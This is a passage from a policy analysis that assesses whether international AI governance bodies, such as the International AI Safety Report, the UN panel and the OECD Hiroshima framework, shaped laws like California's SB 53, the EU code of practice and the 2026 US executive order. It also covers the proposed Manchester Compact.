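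The remaining members also adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, after American negotiators had left the talks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a treaty this broad might not have been possible if the United States had taken part, though they expect the American absence to reduce the WHO's knowledge and programmes.

The pandemic treaty is the most hopeful precedent for AI, but it is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons. Governments had negotiated for about three years with the United States present, so the text was largely complete when it withdrew. They also left one of the hardest questions, how to share virus samples and the resulting benefits, to a later annex. Finally, a pandemic treaty binds governments that run their own health systems, whereas a treaty on frontier AI without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct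 authority over the leading developers.

### Which conditions the AI bodies share

The size of the lost contribution made a great difference. A few governments could replace $2 million a year for the IPCC, but nobody replaced the whole American contribution to the WHO. The AI bodies are cheap enough for a few governments to fund, and neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel lists the US government as a donor. But the IPCC's recent troubles suggest that governments may be less willing to help a second time, especially if they are short of money themselves, so it is more reassuring to have several current donors than several possible ones.

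A larger organization can protect a small body it hosts only if the host is solvent. The OECD gives the Hiroshima framework staff and an established membership. The UN is a less secure host. Toda Peace Institute's *From reform to reinvention* (2026) puts American arrears to the UN in the billions of dollars and cites a warning from the Secretary-General that cash could run out by the middle of 2026. The UN panel still published its report that July, and the Dialogue still met. But the panel relies on existing UN staff, and the United States can strain the budget that funds them by paying late, without voting on the panel again.

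Experts can often carry on without their government. The American universities that nominated IPCC authors had to build a substitute for a federal process. The UN panel and the Safety Report hardly need such a substitute because their members and writers serve as individuals, so they are better placed than the IPCC to continue without a government's support. The network of safety institutes is worse placed than any of them because its members are government offices. If Washington withdrew the American institute, professors could contribute research but could not take over its agreements with companies to test models before release.

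### When the departing state's companies hold the evidence

AI differs most from climate in how much an international body depends on the departing state's information. The IPCC assesses published research, much of it based on measurements that many countries take and share. Losing American satellites or ocean buoys would hurt, but European and Asian instruments also observe the climate. By contrast, a few companies, most of them American, hold much of the important evidence about frontier AI.

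Commodity organisations offer a closer comparison. In 1991 Australia, which produced 30% of the world's bauxite (the ore of aluminium), announced that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association lost money, market power and leadership together, and ceased to exist in 1997, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The other members could not replace Australia's share of the world's bauxite. The parallel is imperfect because producers' associations needed control over supply to influence a market, while a scientific panel needs only enough access to describe what is happening.

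That access depends only partly on the US government. Developers can give outsiders access whatever their government's position on international bodies, and EU and Californian law still require some disclosures. Researchers anywhere can also test open-weight models, though these are some months behind the best closed ones.

A hostile American government could still do harm without leaving any international body. It could discourage companies from answering foreign questions, or withhold what its own institute learns from testing their models. Because Biden's 2023 order was repealed, even a more cooperative administration would have less evidence to share with other governments. Japan, Germany or a foundation could replace lost American funding for a secretariat within a year, but none of them could order an American developer to hand over its test results.

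## Whether the international bodies changed what governments and companies did

Only governments with authority over frontier developers can demand the evidence those companies hold. An international body therefore offsets a national retreat mainly by getting such a government, or a company, to act differently. The table shows each body's results on the five tests, along with participation by the United States, which made most of the retreats.

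| Body | Kept working | United States took part | Funding outside US control | Content held up | Changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Yes, but no third edition announced | Commented on the 2026 draft, did not endorse it | Yes, Britain pays | Yes, on fewer risks | Plausibly, in California |
| UN panel | Yes | No, though two Americans serve as individuals | Partly, since it relies on UN staff | Mostly | No trace yet |
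| Dialogue | Yes | Yes, through an adviser | Partly, for the same reason | Weak on safety | No trace yet |
| Hiroshima framework | Yes | Yes, as did most large developers | Partly, since the US belongs to the OECD | Yes, but nobody checks the answers | Small changes that companies reported themselves |
| AI summits | Yes | Yes, but refused to sign in Paris | Yes, hosts pay | No, severe risks vanished after Seoul | Yes, company frameworks |
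| Network of institutes | Yes, with less joint testing | Yes, but not in the 2025 tests | Mostly, since members fund their own institutes | Partly | No trace outside the institutes |

All six bodies kept working, so the last column matters most. Influence is documented if the people who made a decision acknowledged the international source, either themselves or in the text they adopted. It is plausible if the dates and wording fit but something else could explain the decision, and unsupported if there is no evidence beyond assertion. Even where the source is documented, the outcome might have been the same without it.

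### Company frameworks and California's SB 53

The summits' clearest effect on companies came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first ones around the start of the Paris summit in February 2025, and xAI released a draft that month. The timing is strong evidence that the Seoul deadline influenced them. Trump had revoked the 2023 order in January, so no federal rule required them to publish. The commitments offset the national retreat only weakly, however, because each company decided what its framework contained and could rewrite it later.

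California then made the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators call voluntary frameworks an "industry best practice" but find that some developers' reporting is inconsistent and insufficient. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must:

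- publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

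SB 53 restores part of the executive order that Trump revoked. The public can now read summaries of test results that companies previously had to give only to the federal government. But the law does not require companies to report planned training runs or large computing clusters, as the order did.

The Safety Report is connected to SB 53 through *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). In September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter bill called SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars for advice on governing generative AI. The resulting report quotes the Safety Report's definition of artificial general intelligence as "a potential future AI that equals or surpasses human performance" on nearly all cognitive tasks. Bengio was one of 24 people who reviewed the draft.

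The state report's influence on the law is documented. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Senator Scott Wiener amended his bill to include the report's findings the month after the final report came out. The legislature credits the scholars' working group with "sound principles for policy" and copied some of its wording, including the statement that policymakers can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices".

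It is plausible, but not established, that the Safety Report itself influenced SB 53. The legislature's findings do not mention the report, but they refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the report's three categories of risk. The third is systemic risks, such as disruption to the labour market. In their summary of a private discussion, Tanner and colleagues also trace the law's reporting provisions to both documents, but they do not identify the passages.

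California had other reasons to act. The legislature had passed SB 1047 before the first full edition of the Safety Report came out. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's source. When Newsom signed the bill, he cited the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Without the Safety Report, California would probably have passed much the same law but described the risks a little differently.

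### The EU code and Chinese risk categories

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has closer personal ties to the Safety Report. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the report's first full edition, was one of its vice-chairs. Under the AI Act, the code's drafters also had to take "international approaches" into account. The same phrase appears in the Act's passage listing misuse and loss of control among the risks of the most capable models. Legislators had settled that passage before the interim Safety Report came out in May 2024, so it more likely reflects the Bletchley summit and the Hiroshima process.

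The Safety Report plausibly shaped the code, but Bengio and Privitera would have brought the same knowledge to Brussels even if they had never written a report together. The Act had provided for a code in 2024, so the code was not a response to a retreat.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. A company that ignores the OECD's questionnaire has no such legal obligation.

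The evidence for China is thinner. Participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, but they did not say which law. China's best-known document on the subject, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is a set of guidelines with its own categories. The 2024 version separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and the 2025 version added the wider consequences of use. This resembles the Safety Report's scheme, and Chinese experts had worked on the report, so some influence is plausible. However, anyone sorting the risks of a technology might arrive at similar groups, and shared categories do not show that Chinese companies have to do anything they would not otherwise do.

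There is no evidence so far that the Hiroshima framework led frontier developers to disclose new safety information. Google's account of outside tests on Gemini 1.5 may not count as new, because the company had already described external testing in its technical report on the model. New disclosure is more plausible among smaller organisations, some of which had published little about how they manage AI risks. There is no public example of the UN panel or the Dialogue changing a law or company policy, which is unsurprising because the panel first reported and the Dialogue first met in July 2026.

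### Retreats that went ahead, and a treaty that came too late

None of the bodies stopped a retreat. The UN panel published its first report on 1 July, the same month that the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules took force. The law was almost finished by then, and the report could hardly have changed it. The Safety Report had more time, but by 2026 it no longer covered discrimination, one of the main concerns behind those rules. Trump repealed the 2023 order a few days before the first full edition of the Safety Report came out. A stronger criticism is that the American retreat continued for more than a year after that edition had set out the risks of frontier AI.

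The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty, but a year after it opened for signature it had more than a dozen signatories and no ratifications. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the day it opened, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, after the American retreat had begun.

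The convention was therefore not in force when Trump revoked the 2023 order or when Lutnick changed the American institute's remit. Even in force, it might not have prevented either change. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and excludes national defence. Each party may apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies through "other appropriate measures", so a government could argue that voluntary agreements with developers were enough.

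National laws have lasted better, especially those that are hard for a government to undo. Biden's reporting duties were binding, but his successor removed them with a signature because they rested on an executive order. The EU had to pass an amending law to delay its high-risk rules, and it left the duties for general-purpose AI in place. SB 53 is a statute, so a governor cannot revoke it alone, although Congress could override it. International bodies are more useful to legislators writing such laws than to a government that has already decided to deregulate.

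### The American order of June 2026

Trump partly reversed his retreat on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which creates a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, but the order rules out requiring a licence or permit. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Lewis Brisbois, a law firm, calls the order "a notable departure" for an administration that had consistently resisted measures it thought might impede innovation.

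The order is weaker than the duties Trump had repealed, because companies can decline to take part. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives NIST, the American safety institute's parent agency, only a consultative role.

New model capabilities are the most likely cause of the executive order. According to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, it followed reports that frontier models could find and exploit security flaws at scale. The White House had withdrawn an earlier version only weeks before, when technology executives had already arrived for the signing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, see the order as a sign that models with advanced cyber capabilities may require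 closer cooperation between government and industry. The Hugging Face break-in and the UN panel's report came in July, too late to have caused the order. The Safety Report's second edition had appeared in February, but the administration had declined to endorse it, and nothing public connects it to the order.

The administration went a little further on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies agreed to voluntary standards that include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating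 ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Hugging Face incident would explain the promise about unintended access well. The UN panel published its brief on that incident eight days before the signing, probably too late to affect an agreement among six large companies. The midterm elections were five weeks away, so electoral motives are also possible, though they explain the timing better than the contents. Meta and xAI had never answered the OECD's questionnaire, but they signed this agreement, so a president could evidently get a promise from them that the OECD could not.

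### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a wider agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

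1. People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These points cover much of what the UN panel found lacking in July, especially independent checks. But the announcement doesn't mention the panel, the Safety Report, the Dialogue or the Hiroshima framework. Burnham relied on the British AI Security Institute and on conversations with AI company heads. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months" and that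 current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

Burnham also pointed to a cyberattack, apparently carried out with the help of AI, that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. The attack cannot be the origin of the plan, which *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had described two months earlier, on 22 September. The attack may explain his urgency in November, but a change of leadership better explains the plan itself, since he had become prime minister only in July. Public concern probably also helped. He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since he took office.

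The plan became public the day after the UN panel released its brief on loss of control, but a G20 initiative takes longer than a day to prepare, and no evidence supports the claim that the panel prompted it. The Safety Report could more plausibly have influenced Burnham, because the institute that advised him also runs the report's secretariat. But the institute tests frontier models itself and would have known about these risks without the report.

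The compact faces serious obstacles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, also lists pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The G20's record is discouraging too. At its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which Trump boycotted, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI and said that humans must always remain responsible for decisions, as the Deccan Herald reported. Three months later his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not contain the word "safety". The G20 has already produced one compact on AI under the American presidency. The opening passage of the G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) is about productivity,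 competitiveness and economic growth.

### The appearance of governance

The sceptics include Aneja and Gupta, who saw little point in another UN forum without enforcement powers. On this view the bodies may even do harm, because a minister can cite a panel, a dialogue or a voluntary code as proof that someone is dealing with the problem while the governments and companies with real power carry on as before.

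The conduct of the two leading AI powers supports the sceptics. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They did so at a bilateral summit, outside the UN Dialogue. Within a week Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work. The UN bodies' mandate excludes military AI, but they could have discussed incidents.

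Britain offers the best evidence that an international process can delay national rules. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the G20 talks drag on or fail, British developers will have spent another year or more without the law. Burnham's decision to seek agreement first is defensible, because a British law would have limited effect on companies based elsewhere. But California did not wait for other governments, and the EU has regulated foreign developers by setting conditions for access to its market.

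The sceptics are right that the bodies can compel very little, but the claim that they displace regulation has much less support. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it let the bill slip well before anyone proposed a Manchester Compact. The American administration dropped its rules because it thought they hindered innovation, and it attacked the UN panel instead of using it as an excuse not to regulate. A government that wants such an excuse can also create its own voluntary scheme, as the White House did in September.

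### Something to return to

Defenders of the bodies argue that they can be useful even if they change nothing for several years. Political interest in AI safety comes and goes, and a government that regains it after an incident has to act within weeks. It can do so only if someone has kept the evidence up to date, retained experts who know how to test models, and maintained working relations with other countries. Tanner and colleagues report that Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU in Geneva, called for scientific evidence that is both credible and independent, and warned governments against a "race to the bottom".

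The events of 2026 support this point about staff. Burnham could get a technical assessment of self-improving AI because Britain had kept its institute, and he is now offering the institute's expertise to other countries. In the United States, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under the June order may build on the American institute's evaluations. Tanner and colleagues are less sure, and think the assessments and evaluations could run in parallel. Either way, the administration has people who have tested frontier models under agreements with the models' developers.

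But these people work for national institutes, which their own governments fund and direct. Britain announced its institute at the Bletchley summit, so the summit series deserves some of the credit. A government taskforce on frontier AI had already existed for months, though, and Britain would probably have built something similar anyway. When the American and British governments returned to the subject, they turned to their own agencies and to the companies. The June order and the Manchester announcement would probably look much the same if the UN panel, the Dialogue and the Hiroshima framework had never existed.

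The bodies can more plausibly claim to have preserved shared evidence and vocabulary. California's scholars, for example, could take a definition from the Safety Report instead of writing their own. This contribution is modest, but it can end up in law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. The state's Department of Technology must also consider such standards when it reviews the law's definitions each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The British institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If G20 governments accept them, developers may have to account for them in California, even if the US government never signs the compact.
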